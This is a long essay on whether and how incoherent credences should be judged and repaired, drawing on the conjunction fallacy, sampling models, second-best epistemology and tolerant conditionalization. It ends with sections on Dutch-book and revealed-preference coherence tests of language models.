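Keith Stanovich and Richard West tried to separate the explanations by looking at who makes the error. If the experimenters had the wrong norm, or if favouring the conjunction came from a more intelligent reading of the question, we would expect able people to favour it at least as often as others. In their 1998 study of 150 students, about 81% committed the fallacy, and those who did averaged 82 points lower on the SAT, the American college admissions test, than those who avoided it. Stanovich and West found the same pattern on many other tasks, and in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000) they argued that it counts against the idea that most apparent errors are random slips or the experimenters' own mistakes. They did not find the pattern on some problems about base rates, and took this as a sign that the usual norm for those problems might be wrong.

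The correlation is suggestive, but it has several possible explanations. Able students may have more capacity for reasoning. They may also have taken more tests and be better at guessing that a question about a philosophy graduate is meant to test set theory. A lack of raw capacity is also an odd explanation for an error that a person can avoid by noticing that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. According to Tversky and Kahneman, students without statistical training generally noticed that one class included the other but failed to see that this determined the answer.

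In 2008 Stanovich and West reported that the correlation disappears when each person judges only one of the statements. Able students then overrate the likelihood of the feminist bank teller as much as everyone else does. Ability seems to help people resolve a conflict between the rule and the stereotype once they notice it, but not to protect them from the stereotype. Marshall and Meins found that asking adults to think aloud reduced their errors about people but not their errors with poker chips, so the two kinds of error probably have partly different causes. For example, someone who has calculated two products incorrectly needs help with arithmetic more than extra time.

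### Studying thought without a standard

Stanovich and West infer what people ought to do from what able people do. Elqayam and Evans (2011), in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”*, object to inferences of this kind. An answer is not right just because intelligent people give it, any more than it is right just because most people do. Elqayam and Evans use the term "normativism" for the practice of measuring human thought against a normative system.

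In an experiment devised by Peter Wason, people see four cards showing A, K, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They are asked which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. By classical logic, they should turn the A and the 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would refute the rule. Most people turn the A and the 4, or just the A, and for years psychologists counted this as an error. In 1994 Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed that people are trying to learn as much as they can about whether the letters and numbers are related. By that standard, if vowels and even numbers are both rare, turning the 4 is more informative than turning the 7, and the popular choice is close to the best one.

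An experiment can show which norm fits people's choices better, but concluding that they ought to follow that norm would derive an "ought" from an "is". Elqayam and Evans think that psychologists have no good way to settle disputes about which norm people ought to follow, and do not need to. They also object to the reverse inference, in which some researchers treat a correct answer as evidence of analytic reasoning and an incorrect one as evidence of intuition. A person can choose the correct answer, "bank teller", because it is the first option on the page, and the students who preferred the argument from resemblance had just read a valid argument for the other answer.

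Their alternative is to describe what the mind computes without saying whether it should compute that. One example is a theory of how people understand "if". Suppose that in ten days the barometer fell on four, and rain followed on two of those. How probable is it, for a day picked at random, that if the barometer fell, it rained? In classical logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false, so this one is true on the six days the barometer didn't fall as well as the two when rain followed, and its probability is 0.8. On the suppositional theory, people imagine that the barometer fell and ask how likely rain would then be, which gives 0.5. A psychologist can find out which number people give, and test the theory on new cases, without deciding which number they should give. Likewise, the hypothesis that people judge by resemblance predicts their rankings in the Linda problem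 very accurately, and we can state and test it without calling those rankings wrong.

This is a good argument about much of psychology, but it leaves out a question Tversky and Kahneman wanted to answer. They distinguish a positive account of a judgment, which identifies what produced it, from a negative account, which explains why the person did not give the correct response. In the Linda problem, the positive account is that people judge by resemblance. The negative account has to explain why people who accept the conjunction rule in general do not apply it to Linda, and asking for that explanation assumes that the rule applies.

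One reply, *Just the facts, and only the facts, about human rationality?* (2011), goes further and argues that reasoning is a competence and that the concept of competence is normative. To study how people play chess, for instance, we have to distinguish playing from just moving pieces about. That may be right, but studying reasoning would then require only a rough idea of what reasoning is for. Another reply, *A role for normativism* (2011), makes the weaker claim that the descriptive approach may suit some questions but others need a normative one.

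Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, distinguishes tasks that are plainly about probability, such as judging where a body is likely to be from the reports of unreliable witnesses, from tasks that could have many different goals, such as sorting unfamiliar objects into groups. John Anderson's model of sorting uses the rules of probability to form the groups that best predict the objects' unseen features, but nobody would call people irrational for sorting in another way. On this distinction, violating the conjunction rule is an error if the person took the question to be about probability. Hahn also observes that Oaksford and Chater's work brought precise numerical predictions to the study of logical reasoning, which previously had only a collection of qualitative effects. Normative theories can therefore be useful even to psychologists who only want to describe how people reason.

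Whether we need a norm to identify a bias depends on the kind of bias. Evans found that people in Wason's experiment tend to choose the cards that the rule mentions, whether or not those cards are the right ones, and called this matching bias. A forecaster who predicts rain on 60% of days when it rains on 40% is biased in the statistician's sense, and we need only the weather records to discover this. There are no such records for Linda. One statement received an average rating of 5.6 and the other 3.5, and these ratings show a bias only if we add that the first statement cannot be more probable than the second. The conjunction rule is the only norm we need for this.

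### The price of incoherence

If we judge people by whether they achieve their goals, as Elqayam and Evans recommend, then incoherence is a fault only when it gets in the way. In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Hal Arkes, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig searched the research literature for evidence that people who violate rules of coherence, mostly rules about preferences, end up poorer, less healthy or less happy, and found very little. In the standard argument that incoherent preferences are costly, a trader leads someone round a circle of exchanges and takes a fee each time. Real traders rarely do this, and a victim is likely to notice and stop. Arkes and colleagues conclude that coherence is not a universal benchmark of rationality, and that we should ask how well a way of thinking works in its environment.

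Their survey shows that nobody has demonstrated great harm from incoherence, which is weaker than showing that there is none. Few researchers had looked, and it would be hard to separate the effects of incoherence from those of education or luck. In the laboratory, the harm can be easy to see. Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence of their choice appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which looks more typical of a mostly green die but can appear only if the shorter sequence does. Of the students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer one. This gave them about an 8.1% chance of winning instead of about 12.5%, which cost them about $1.10 on average.

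A small loss in a strange game is no reason to judge anyone's life harshly. But Arkes and colleagues' conclusion is about whether incoherence matters, and a person can be at fault for a mistake that matters little. Their evidence bears more directly on how much effort people should spend on avoiding incoherence.

### Sensible sampling, incoherent answers

In *Inquiry under bounds*, Thorstad writes that when people violate a rule of coherence, we can blame either the agent or the theory. Models of mental sampling offer a third option, because they keep the rules of probability and also explain why a sensible person breaks them. The best known is the Bayesian sampler of Jian-Qiao Zhu, Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater (2020). On this model, people estimate a probability by calling a few cases to mind, counting those that fit, and moving the answer toward one half to allow for the small sample. Someone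 who thinks of four women like Linda, none of them a bank teller, should not conclude that Linda has no chance of being one. If someone draws n samples and k of them fit, a simple version of the adjustment gives an estimate of (k + 1) / (n + 2), which here is 1/6. This estimate minimizes expected squared error for someone who began by treating every probability as equally likely.

Suppose that 10% of the women who come to her mind are bank tellers and 8% are feminist bank tellers, which is coherent. She draws ten samples to judge "bank teller" but only four to judge "feminist bank teller", because the more complicated description takes longer to think about. Her estimates will average (1 + 1) / 12, or about 0.17, for "bank teller" and (0.32 + 1) / 6, or 0.22, for "feminist bank teller". She will rate the conjunction higher about 52% of the time, lower 19% of the time, and the same otherwise.

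This result depends heavily on the assumption about sample sizes. If she drew ten samples for each, the averages would be 0.17 and 0.15, in the right order, and she would commit the fallacy only 28% of the time. Noise alone therefore cannot account for rates like 85%. The assumption is also doubtful in some cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave one group of students a minute to list seven-letter words ending in "ing", and another group a minute to list seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. The first group averaged 6.4 words and the second 2.9, although every word of the first kind is also of the second. Here the narrower class was easier to sample, and the error came from the way memory is organised.

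Later tests have supported sampling in general. A rival model, in which people occasionally misread their own samples and count a remembered bank teller as something else, predicts almost the same average answers as the Bayesian sampler. Sundh, Zhu, Chater and Sanborn compared the models in *A Unified Explanation of Variability and Bias in Human Probability Judgments* (2023) by how much people's answers to the same question vary. Answers vary most when they average around one half, as expected if each comes from a small sample, and the exact relationship between average and variability favoured the Bayesian sampler.

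Like the forecaster who drew one sample per question, a person who thinks this way may be using a reasonable method even though her answers conflict. We have little reason to blame her unless she saw both answers together and could easily have corrected one.

### Which part of her is incoherent

We have been assuming that the person's answers reveal her credences. Tversky and Kahneman quote the statistician Dennis Lindley's remark that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out", but suspect that incoherence is "more than skin deep". The sampling model makes it hard to tell who is right. Aronowitz argues in *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* that almost every theory of approximately rational thought has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent into different parts.

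Aronowitz's main example is about preferences. You slightly prefer the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles on a menu, then notice that the restaurant also serves Lanzhou noodles, which you like less than the Xi'an kind. You now lean toward the Xi'an noodles. An option you won't choose should not reverse your preference between the other two. Andrew Howes and colleagues explain such reversals with what Aronowitz calls a structural model. In this model, you have stable, consistent preferences but can only observe them through noisy samples, and the comparison with the Lanzhou noodles gives you some evidence that you value the Xi'an noodles highly. Thomas Icard's work suggests a dispositional model with the same mathematics, in which your preferences *are* your tendencies to produce one sample or another. He compares a mind to a board of pegs that scatters falling balls into a bell curve, even though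 the curve is not written down anywhere in the board.

Aronowitz extends the point to credences. The structural and dispositional views predict the same answers from the woman who samples from memory, but they assign her different faults. On the structural view, her credences about Linda are 0.10 and 0.08, which are coherent, and her only fault is that she cannot read them accurately. On the dispositional view, her credences include the way she samples, with its noise and bias, so they are incoherent, although her answers express them faithfully.

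We can't choose between the two descriptions by asking which is closer to the ideal agent, because each makes her rational in one respect and irrational in another, and there is no obvious way to weigh the two. Aronowitz also argues that the ideal agent of decision theory has no inner workings. A Dutch book argument, for example, concerns the bets an agent would accept, so it cannot distinguish between two mechanisms that lead to the same bets. Brain scans would not settle the matter without a theory of what makes something in a brain a credence. Simplicity helps us choose only when someone's answers hardly vary, which makes a complicated disposition unnecessary, or when they vary so wildly that she would almost never be consulting the tidy set of credences we posited. Most people are somewhere in between. Aronowitz thinks we need further norms, designed for imperfect agents, about matters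 like efficiency and partial coherence.

Her argument limits how far we can use the ideal standard to assign fault, since we cannot apply a rule for credences until we know which part of a person the credences are. It is less of a problem for judgments about the reasoner's answers or method. The structural and dispositional views both imply that "0.17" and "0.22" conflict, that they came from ten and four samples respectively, and that with a thousand samples for each question the reasoner's answers would settle near 0.10 and 0.08. The views disagree about whether she would then have found out what she believed all along, as the structural view implies, or changed her mind, as the dispositional view implies.

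## Correcting incoherence without making things worse

Changing one of a person's conflicting credences until they fit together can do harm, because the one that changes may be the one her evidence supports. Suppose the clouds and the barometer support a credence of 0.9 in rain tomorrow, and a forecaster has that credence. But tomorrow is the village fair, which she has believed since childhood always stays dry, and she cannot get her credence in no rain below 0.6. Her two credences add up to 1.5 instead of 1. As long as she can't lower the 0.6, the smallest change that would make her coherent is to lower her credence in rain to 0.4.

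If the probability of rain is 0.9, the best credences are 0.9 in rain and 0.1 in no rain, which have an expected Brier score of 0.18. Each credence that differs from its best value adds the square of the difference. The stuck credence of 0.6 in no rain therefore adds (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25. If she becomes coherent by lowering her credence in rain to 0.4, that adds another 0.25, which doubles the excess over the best score.

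| Credence in rain | Credence in no rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.245 | 0.845 | 0.305 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 | 0.18 |

The third row gives the coherent pair nearest to hers by straight-line distance. Adopting it would improve her score by 0.125 whatever the weather, but she would have to change both credences, and she can change only one.

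Whether the repair to 0.4 does harm depends on the evidence. It makes her score 0.35 worse if it rains and 0.65 better if it stays dry. On average, it therefore worsens her score if the probability of rain is above 0.65 and improves it if the probability is below that. The repair can also affect what she does. If she asks herself whether it will rain before deciding to hire a tent, a credence of 0.9 guides her well. After the repair, both of her credences would mislead her.

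### The theory of the second best

In 1956 the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved a general result about situations in which something prevents us from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome. They showed that meeting the remaining conditions may then not be the best we can do. Many philosophers have applied this "theory of the second best" to belief, and Daoust checks whether the mathematics supports them. He starts by distinguishing four things that "approximating an ideal" can mean:

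1. getting each quantity as close as possible to its ideal value;
2. getting as much value as possible, and so coming close to the value of the ideal;
3. sharing as many features as possible with the ideal;
4. keeping as many as possible of the relationships between quantities that hold in the ideal.

Making credences add up to 1 can conflict with moving them closer to the ideal values. When the forecaster changes 0.9 to 0.4, her credences add up to 1, but they are further from the ideal values and she expects a worse score.

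Daoust thinks it is obvious that sharing features with the ideal can be a mistake. If the ideal party has 100 guests and 100 pieces of cake, and nobody comes, you should not bake 100 pieces. Keeping the ideal relationships between features looks more sensible, because one piece per guest is still the right ratio when there are no guests. The theory of the second best shows that even this can fail.

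His example is a shopper whose welfare is ab + bc + ca, where a, b and c are her amounts of apples, bananas and cherries. She can have only combinations for which a + b²c² + (b² + c²)/4 = 1. Her best choice is about 0.577 apples, 0.668 bananas and 0.668 cherries, which gives a welfare of about 1.218. At this point, the rate at which she could swap a little of one fruit for another without changing her welfare equals the rate at which the constraint lets her swap them. For bananas and cherries, this means having equal amounts of each.

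Daoust then adds a constraint that upsets the balance between apples and cherries, as a tax that doubled the price of apples might. If the shopper still has equal amounts of bananas and cherries, her welfare is about 1.097. If she instead chooses 0.328 apples, 0.626 bananas and 0.946 cherries, it is about 1.108. The example shows that keeping an ideal relationship can be a mistake, though here the mistake lowers her welfare by only about 1%.

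The theorem applies when we want to maximise or minimise something that depends on at least three continuous quantities, a constraint limits their combinations, and we cannot find the best value of each quantity separately. Daoust gives some signs that quantities are not separable in this way. A car and petrol are useful only together, a second car matters more if the first breaks down, and driving and drinking may each be enjoyable but are a bad combination. If the quantities are separable, approximation is safe in the theorem's sense.

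The forecaster's case is simpler than the theorem because she has only two credences and the Brier score penalizes each separately. The best credence in rain is 0.9 whatever her credence in no rain, so she should keep the credence she has got right. She goes wrong only if she tries to preserve the sum of her credences.

### When norms compete

The theorem applies only to quantities that vary continuously, but a person either satisfies an ordinary Bayesian requirement or does not. Daoust therefore uses Julia Staffel's idea of measuring how far someone is from satisfying the requirements. He imagines Anna, who has credences a in A, b in B and c in not-B. She knows that A and B are independent and that the chance that both are true is 0.5. Her score is (ab − 0.5)² + (b + c − 1)², and a lower score is better. The first term measures how far she departs from the known chance, and the second measures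 how far she departs from coherence.

Daoust assumes that Anna's psychology allows only combinations for which ab + bc + ca = 1. She can still score zero, with credences of about 0.772, 0.648 and 0.352. He then adds a second constraint that rules this out. Her best possible score is now about 0.0198, with credences of 0.892, 0.701 and 0.235. Her credences in B and not-B then add up to only 0.936. Making them add up to 1 would raise her score to about 0.0245, leaving her further from meeting the two norms overall.

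Anna's constraints are artificial, and it is hard to think of a real bias that would produce the second one. Daoust admits that the theorem leaves out many problems that limited minds face, because a lack of time or memory restricts which operations someone can carry out, not which combinations of credences they can have. The example still refutes the general claim that someone who cannot satisfy every norm should at least be coherent.

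Anna's score treats the two norms separately. Jackson reports that Staffel calls this the piecemeal strategy. The bundle strategy instead measures the distance to the nearest credences that satisfy both norms. Suppose the forecaster's norms are to be coherent and to match her evidence. Only 0.9 and 0.1 satisfy both. Her present credences are a straight-line distance of 0.5 from that pair. The repair to 0.4 and 0.6 would increase the distance to about 0.707, so it counts as a change for the worse under the bundle strategy.

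The piecemeal strategy can give a different answer. Her credence in no rain is stuck, so its departure from the evidence is the same whatever she does. If we add the square of her departure from coherence to the square of her credence in rain's departure from the evidence, credences in rain of 0.9 and 0.4 both score 0.25. A credence of 0.65 does better, scoring 0.125, although it breaks both norms. Staffel also found in her own model that a thinker who cannot comply with one principle of rationality must sometimes violate others to be as little irrational as possible.

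A compromise of 0.65 would halve the sure loss that a bookmaker could impose, from 0.50 to 0.25, but it would worsen the forecaster's expected Brier score from 0.43 to about 0.49. A forecaster who cares only about accuracy should therefore keep 0.9. The compromise makes sense only for someone who also values coherence for its own sake.

Daoust's second example applies the theorem to scientific communities, building on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's work. Scientists find more truths if they use diverse methods, rely on each other's results and criticise each other's work, but they have limited time and money. These activities also interact. Scientists have to read each other's work to criticise it, and their criticism is more useful if they approach a problem differently, but those differences make it harder to rely on each other's conclusions. If a community cannot have the ideal diversity,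 the ideal balance between trust and criticism may no longer be best for it. The theorem fits scientific communities more naturally than it fits Anna's credences, though nobody knows the exact function that a community should maximise.

### Duties an ideal agent does not have

The philosopher Joshua DiPaolo argues that fallible people have duties of their own, in addition to the norms they share with ideal agents. Schwarz's *DiPaolo on second best epistemology* illustrates this with a restaurant bill. An ideal agent never makes a mistake in dividing the bill, so she should not waste time checking her answer. The rest of us should sometimes check, and this duty is not a weaker version of one that the ideal agent has.

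Looking for incoherence is a duty of the same kind. The forecaster has a reason to check that her credences in rain and no rain add up to one, because she may have made a mistake. An ideal agent has no incoherence to find, so if the forecaster simply imitated one, she would skip the check and leave her mistakes uncorrected.

DiPaolo applies the idea to disagreement. Suppose two jurors study the same evidence, and one becomes confident that the defendant is guilty, the other that he is innocent. If the first juror has assessed the evidence correctly, ideally she should not change her mind. But people make mistakes assessing evidence, so DiPaolo thinks she should compensate by becoming less confident. *Higher-order evidence and non-ideal rationality* similarly suggests that someone who receives evidence that 23 times 17 is not 391 should ordinarily become less confident in that answer, even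 though it is right. The post adds that we would need a good model of non-ideal agents to settle the question.

It is unclear when these extra duties apply. According to Schwarz, DiPaolo thinks a disposition to make mistakes is enough. Schwarz objects that some people make mistakes only because they are not trying, and arguably they should just try. He also asks whether the actual risk of a mistake matters or the person's own uncertainty about it. These can differ, since someone who calculates reliably may have misleading evidence that she has made a mistake, and someone who calculates unreliably may have good reason to trust herself. Schwarz tentatively suggests that the extra duties apply when someone cannot "transparently" comply with the ideal norm. A person unsure whether she will divide the bill correctly is in this position, even if she would get it right.

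His first objection matters for the forecaster. We assumed that she had tried to lower her credence in no rain and failed. But if she has never looked at the weather records for past fairs, she should do so before she settles for second best. Philosophers use a similar example about Professor Procrastinate, who should ideally agree to review a manuscript and then write the review. If he cannot bring himself to write it, he should decline, but his reluctance to start does not prove that he cannot.

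### Learning from an incoherent starting point

People with incoherent credences sometimes have to respond to new evidence before they can make those credences coherent. Staffel (2017), in *Should I Pretend I'm Perfect?*, asks whether they should form new credences as an ideal agent would, and finds that this does not always give the best results.

One way updating can go wrong is by making a person more incoherent than they were before. This can happen to Ann in the example where a coin toss decides whether she or Bea ends up closer to coherence. If the coin lands heads, Ann's total falls from 1.2 to 0.36, which leaves her more incoherent than she was before the toss.

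We could avoid this by rescaling her credences to add up to 1, but Babic gives a case where this is not always possible. Suppose a coin's chance of landing tails, θ, could be anything from 0 to 1, and a statistician represents her opinion about θ by a curve whose height is 1/(1 − θ). Her credences are coherent only if the area under the curve is 1, but the area is infinite because the curve rises so steeply near θ = 1. If the coin lands heads, she multiplies the height by 1 − θ, which gives a flat line at height 1, and her credences become coherent. If it lands tails, she multiplies the height by θ, and the area is still infinite, so no rescaling can make it 1.

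Statisticians sometimes use starting points with infinite totals, called improper priors. Babic concludes that what matters after learning is whether someone's credences can be rescaled to a total of 1, and that ranking incoherent people by their distance from coherence can be misleading. He also says that keeping such a ranking requires a different rule for updating.

De Bona and Staffel propose one called tolerant conditionalization. An updating plan specifies which credences a person will adopt if she learns a particular thing. The plan satisfies tolerant conditionalization if adding it to her present credences does not increase the sure loss that a bookmaker could impose, with the stake on each bet limited to 1. For someone whose credences are coherent, this is ordinary conditionalization. For someone whose credences are incoherent, there is a simple way to find a permissible plan:

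1. Find coherent credences as near as possible to her present ones, measured by adding up the changes.
2. Conditionalize those coherent credences on the evidence she might receive.
3. Plan to adopt the results.

De Bona and Staffel's example has a simple version about the weather. Suppose the forecaster has these credences:

- 0.4 that the barometer will fall and it will rain
- 0.4 that the barometer will fall and it will stay dry
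- 0.9 that the barometer will fall
- 0.1 that it will not fall

The first two should add up to the third but are 0.1 short. The smallest correction is to raise the first two by a total of 0.1. If she raises each to 0.45, her planned credence in rain if the barometer falls is 0.45 / 0.9 = 0.5. She could instead add the whole 0.1 to either one, so any planned credence from 4/9 to 5/9 satisfies the rule.

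Planning to adopt a credence of 0.5 leaves her maximum sure loss at 0.10, the same as with no plan. But if she plans to adopt a credence of 0.3, the bookmaker can combine three bets, making the last only if the barometer falls.

| Bet | Barometer does not fall | It falls and it rains | It falls and stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sells a ticket on "falls and dry" for 0.40 | +0.40 | +0.40 | −0.60 |
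| She pays 0.63 for a ticket worth 0.70 if it falls | −0.63 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| After a fall, she sells a ticket on rain for 0.30 | no bet | −0.70 | +0.30 |
| Total | −0.23 | −0.23 | −0.23 |

Her plan therefore adds 0.13 to her sure loss. De Bona and Staffel call this increase her plan incoherence. It lets us compare the plans of people who are already incoherent, all of whom would fail an ordinary Dutch book test.

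A rule for ideally rational agents can mislead someone in this position. Under ordinary conditionalization, she would divide 0.4 by 0.9 and plan a credence of about 0.44, which happens to be acceptable with the credences above. But if her credence that the barometer will not fall were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the nearest coherent credences would keep the two 0.4s and lower the 0.9 to 0.8, so only a plan of 0.5 would be acceptable. Following the usual formula would then add about 0.044 to her sure loss.

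Tolerant conditionalization also handles the case of Ann and Bea. If they follow it, both become coherent after one toss, so the toss no longer determines which of them is more incoherent. Rescaling is one of the updates the rule allows. Babic would object that making both coherent erases the differences in coherence between them. De Bona and Staffel can reply that the best available update ought to remove incoherence, and that we can still use plan incoherence to tell better updates from worse ones when people fall short of the best. This is a good reply for a finite list of credences, but their rule does not cover the statistician whose credences have an infinite total.

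According to De Bona and Staffel, a plan that satisfies the rule has a practical benefit, which other considerations can outweigh. They do not present the rule as a requirement of rationality or as a procedure to follow. Suppose the forecaster discovers that she based both of her 0.4s on summer records although it is winter, and that the winter records give 0.7 for "falls and rain" and 0.2 for "falls and dry". She should then plan a credence in rain of 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. This is well outside the range from 4/9 to 5/9, but she knows what her mistake was and should correct it.

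### Choosing a repair

Tolerant conditionalization also applies to someone who has learned nothing new, in which case it means moving to the nearest coherent credences. This gives little guidance for the forecaster on the day before the fair. If we measure distance by adding up the changes, her credences of 0.9 and 0.6 are equally near to 0.9 and 0.1, the best repair in our original table, and to 0.4 and 0.6, the worst.

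Moving to the nearest coherent credences is sensible when nobody can tell where the mistake lies. For example, an analyst may inherit an incoherent table of probabilities pooled from many people, with no record of their reasons. If she replaces it with the nearest coherent table by straight-line distance, the Brier score will improve however the events turn out. As with measuring incoherence, she needs to know which tables are coherent, but not what an ideal agent would think about the events in them.

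When the evidence is available, going back to it is usually better. If the forecaster wrote 0.6 when she meant 0.1, she should correct it. Unlike moving to the nearest coherent pair, this doesn't guarantee a better score, since on a dry day 0.9 and 0.1 score 1.62 and her original credences score 0.97. But it has the lowest expected score given her evidence. This repair relies on more of the ideal than the previous one, because she needs a view about which credences the evidence supports. She still doesn't have to be logically omniscient or have opinions about everything else.

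She should leave an incoherence alone if removing it would take more effort than it is worth, or if the only repair she can make would spoil a well-supported credence. In the second case, she can limit the damage by relying on the well-supported credence when she makes decisions and refusing to buy both tickets from a bookmaker. She needs the rules of probability to see the conflict and a measure of accuracy to compare her options, but she shouldn't copy the ideal agent's coherence. Similarly, the hiker in Sen's example can compare the heights of two places she can reach without knowing which mountain is the tallest. Even if the hiker did know, walking towards that mountain might take her down into a valley, and if a river blocked the way across, she would end up lower than if she had climbed the nearer hill.

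This permission is easy to abuse. A conspiracy theorist could say that his favourite credence is the well-supported one and that everything in conflict with it is stuck. The forecaster is justified in keeping 0.9 because her evidence makes rain more than 65% likely, not because she prefers it. She therefore has to go back to the evidence at least once before she can know that she should leave the conflict alone.

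## Testing language models for incoherence

Adding two numbers was enough to reveal the forecaster's conflict, but she needed evidence about the weather to decide how to fix it. People who evaluate language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often lack evidence about which answers are correct. They can't score a forecast about next year until that year is over, and some questions have no agreed answer. They can still test for incoherence, because that requires only the model's answers and the logical relations between the questions.

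The tester asks a model for several related probabilities or choices, checks whether they are consistent with each other, and reports the size of any violation. Early tests checked particular coherence rules. In 2024, Jian-Qiao Zhu and Thomas Griffiths found systematic incoherence in probabilities from several families of models. In 2025, Daniel Paleka and colleagues checked whether models' forecasts for a claim were consistent with their forecasts for its negation, and ran similar checks on conjunctions and conditional probabilities.

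### Betting against stock market forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, test everything the axioms imply for a set of forecasts. They gave each model a stock's returns on the previous 60 trading days, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day. The scaled return could be below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, or above 1. These four ranges and their combinations make 14 events that are neither certain nor impossible. The model answered each question in a separate session, so it could not see its other answers. A linear program then found the bets with the largest guaranteed profit per unit staked.

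In one case the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to "from −1 to 0", 0.3833 to "from 0 to 1", and 0.8167 to "from −1 to 1". The first two probabilities add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker who buys a ticket on each narrow range and sells one on the wide range gains 0.0334 however the stock moves, which is about 0.011 per unit staked.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models on 100 combinations of stock and date. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, although the sample included newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Its average sure loss was about 0.002 per unit staked, compared with about 0.2 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent model. This loss equals the largest single change needed to restore coherence. On average, GPT-OSS-120B could therefore have become coherent by moving no answer more than about 0.2 percentage points, an error few users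 would notice. Mistral Small would have had to move some answers by about 20 points, which is enough to easily mislead users.

The models differed much less in accuracy, with average squared errors between 0.197 and 0.216. The rankings by coherence and by accuracy were similar, with a correlation of 0.91, so coherence may be a useful clue to accuracy when nobody can measure accuracy directly. But a model can be perfectly coherent and still inaccurate, for example if it is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. Andrews and Sarkar also asked about returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead, the last of which nobody can check until 2035, and found average sure losses of 0.007 to 0.008.

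Questions with more logical connections produced more incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about what two stocks would do together, the sure loss rose by about 0.0024. Adding questions can never lower the sure loss, so they also compared question sets of equal size. Each set had four questions about one stock and four about both, and the loss was about 0.001 higher when the four joint probabilities had to add up to one of the single-stock probabilities.

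### Wording, noise and separate sessions

Small changes in wording can have a large effect on a model's coherence. Andrews and Sarkar added irrelevant notes to their questions to GPT-OSS-120B, and some of these increased its incoherence about tenfold. One of the worst was a remark that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%. Even a remark about having had coffee that morning made the model less coherent. Telling the model how many past returns fell in each range made it more coherent, but instructing it to count them itself and start from the proportions made it less coherent.

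We might excuse some of these effects if the notes contained evidence, since an investor's optimism could be a reason to expect a rise. Even then, a model that raises its probability of a rise should lower its probability of no rise by the same amount. If the number 70 instead raises every answer, a claim and its negation can both go from 0.5 to 0.55.

Language models can also give conflicting answers by chance. They usually choose their words partly at random, so their answers to the same question can vary, and answers to related questions can conflict even if their averages would not. Averaging over several runs helps, because the sure loss on the averaged answers is never greater than the average sure loss of the separate runs. It helped only slightly for GPT-OSS-120B, since 95% of its answers were identical in all five runs. This model's incoherence was mostly stable, unlike that of the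 person who estimates probabilities from a few memories.

When Andrews and Sarkar asked all 14 questions in one session, the incoherence almost disappeared, and rounding could explain what remained. This makes it harder to blame the model for conflicting answers in separate sessions, where it couldn't see its earlier answers. But real users ask their questions in separate sessions, and someone who relies on two conflicting answers is not helped by the fact that the model would have detected the conflict if it had seen both.

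It is also unclear whether a model has one set of beliefs. The same program can answer as a cautious banker or as an excited gambler, and there is no obvious reason the two should agree. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, recommends assigning the model a single role for each group of questions and testing coherence only within that role. He would still count different answers to two phrasings of one question as a violation. A tester therefore has to decide which changes of wording amount to a new role. Andrews and Sarkar avoid part of the problem by claiming only that the model's responses are incoherent, whether or not they express beliefs.

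### What an exact test proves

Andrews's paper proposes tests but reports no experiments. The tests are based on representation theorems, which state that behaviour obeys certain axioms if and only if some objective, such as a probability distribution or a utility function, could account for it. De Finetti's theorem, which Andrews and Sarkar use, is one. Andrews describes two others that apply to choices.

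One test uses shopping choices. Suppose apples cost £1 and loaves cost £2, and a model spends £8 on two apples and three loaves when it could have bought three apples and two loaves for £7. When the prices are reversed, it spends £8 on three apples and two loaves, though two apples and three loaves would have cost £7. Each time it pays extra to avoid the combination it chose the other time. If more food is always better, no utility function can explain both choices. Sydney Afriat proved that choices from budgets like these fit some utility function exactly when they contain no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of comparisons. One measure of the violation is how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove it, which here is an eighth, from £8 to £7.

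The other test concerns bets, which involve both credences and preferences. Suppose a rain ticket pays £5 if it rains, a dry ticket pays £5 if it doesn't, and the model can buy fractions of either. When rain tickets cost £2 and dry tickets cost £1, the model has £7 to spend and buys three rain tickets and one dry ticket. When both cost £1, it has £12 to spend and buys two rain tickets and ten dry tickets. These choices pass the shopping test, because the second combination would have cost £14 when the model had only £7. But no credence in rain can explain them if an extra pound is never worth more to someone who already has more money.

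The first purchase implies that a little extra money was worth twice as much to the model if it rained as if it stayed dry. With the second purchase, the model stood to have less money if it rained and more if it stayed dry, so extra money if it rained should have been worth more than twice as much. The model should have bought more rain tickets when they became cheaper, but it bought fewer. In 2015, Federico Echenique and Kota Saito found the general condition that such purchases must meet to be consistent. According to Andrews, nobody seems to have applied their test to a language model.

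Andrews calls these tests exact because a model that passes one cannot fail any further test of the same answers by the same standard. Checking the storm forecasts two villages at a time was not exact, because it missed the conflict among all six. But even an exact test covers only the questions the tester asks, so it would have missed that conflict if the tester had left out one of the six.

These tests don't show whether a model meets other standards. The test for bets counts a preference for known risks over unknown ones as a violation, although some people think that preference is sensible. A model that passes every test might still have absurd credences or terrible goals, because the theorems guarantee only that some objective fits its answers, not that the objective is good. Andrews therefore wants to use these tests alongside measures of accuracy and human feedback.

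### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

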